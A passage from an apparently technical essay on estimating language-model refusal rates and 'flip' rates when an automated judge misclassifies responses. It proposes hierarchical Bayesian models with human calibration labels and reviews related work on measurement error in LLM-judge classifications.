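No formula that uses only m, B, s and f can distinguish these models. Subtracting the any-flip rate expected from a steady model doesn't work either, because the model and the judge may both cause flips on the same prompt, and that prompt is counted only once.

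With exact counts of refusals for each prompt, an evaluator could in principle recover the averages of higher powers of p_i one at a time. But recovering the average of p_i^20 means dividing by J^20, which multiplies errors by about 4 when J is 0.93 and by about 10,000 when J is 0.63. Larsen's headline figures are any-flip rates over 20 responses, so an evaluator could not correct them from the published percentages, even knowing the judge's s and f exactly.

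### Estimating the prompts and the judge together

A hierarchical model avoids dividing by powers of J. It treats every prompt's refusal rate as unknown but assumes that the rates come from a common distribution, which the data help to estimate. A basic version for refusals would have four parts:

p_i ~ a distribution with some prompts at exactly 0, some at exactly 1 and the rest between

x_i ~ Binomial(k, f + (s − f)p_i)

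c₁ ~ Binomial(n₁, s)

c₀ ~ Binomial(n₀, f)

Here x_i is the number of refusals reported for prompt i, and c₁ and c₀ are the numbers of labelled refusals and non-refusals that the judge classified as refusals. Fitting the four parts together gives a range of plausible values for every unknown. The evaluator calculates the any-flip rate from the p_i in each plausible set of values, which gives a range for that rate too. Every p_i stays between 0 and 1, so the impossible results no longer occur.

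Correcting for judge errors requires calibration data. A model that refuses 98 per cent of the time on every prompt, scored by a judge with perfect sensitivity, produces the same verdicts as a model that always refuses, scored by a judge with s = 0.98. More verdicts can't separate these explanations, so the answer depends on the calibration labels and on the prior, the range of values that the analyst considers plausible beforehand.

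Epidemiologists have used similar models for antibody tests. *A hierarchical Bayesian model for estimating age-specific COVID-19 infection fatality rates* (2023) estimates infection rates alongside each test's sensitivity and specificity. Because small samples provided little information about the tests, it uses informative priors. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) warns that adding characteristics such as location to a model of this kind can bias the estimated prevalence if the priors are too weak. A refusal model with separate terms for topic, language and wording could have the same problem.

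A statistical model of repeated verdicts needs another level, because some responses are harder to judge than others. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models judge 250 answers ten times each under three sets of instructions. In the subset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten verdicts carried only as much information as one or two independent ones. A standard model that assumed independence produced 95 per cent intervals for the judges' false-acceptance rates in 42 settings, and none of the intervals contained the value calculated from human labels.

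Their alternative gives each answer its own chance of a positive verdict, drawn from a distribution around the judge's average. On the balanced data, about 90 per cent of its intervals for that error rate contained the value from human labels, but they were about twelve times as wide. Without human labels, the method generally needs at least five verdicts per answer, and in simulations it still underestimated the judge's errors when repeated verdicts were very highly correlated. When the judge was better than chance, labelling a tenth of the answers cut the average error in the estimated share of right answers from 12.2 to 2.7 points. However, the researchers chose labelled samples that matched the true mix, which makes the result look better than it should.

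Labels are still needed even with several judges. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) separates the effects of the item, the judge and the test conditions without using correct answers, but its estimate for each item is the panel's consensus, including any mistakes the judges share.

A natural extension for a flip study is a statistical model that combines the two levels. Each prompt has a refusal rate, and each response has a true label and its own chance of a "refusal" verdict, which averages s or f depending on that label. The model would be fitted to data from the nested design, plus blind human labels for a random sample of responses from every language model. The analyst could also let s and f vary by topic around a shared average, so that estimates for topics with few labels draw on data from the rest. Neither Larsen nor Kadadekar fitted a statistical model like this, and it would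 first need testing on simulated verdicts, including cases where the judge's errors repeat within a prompt.
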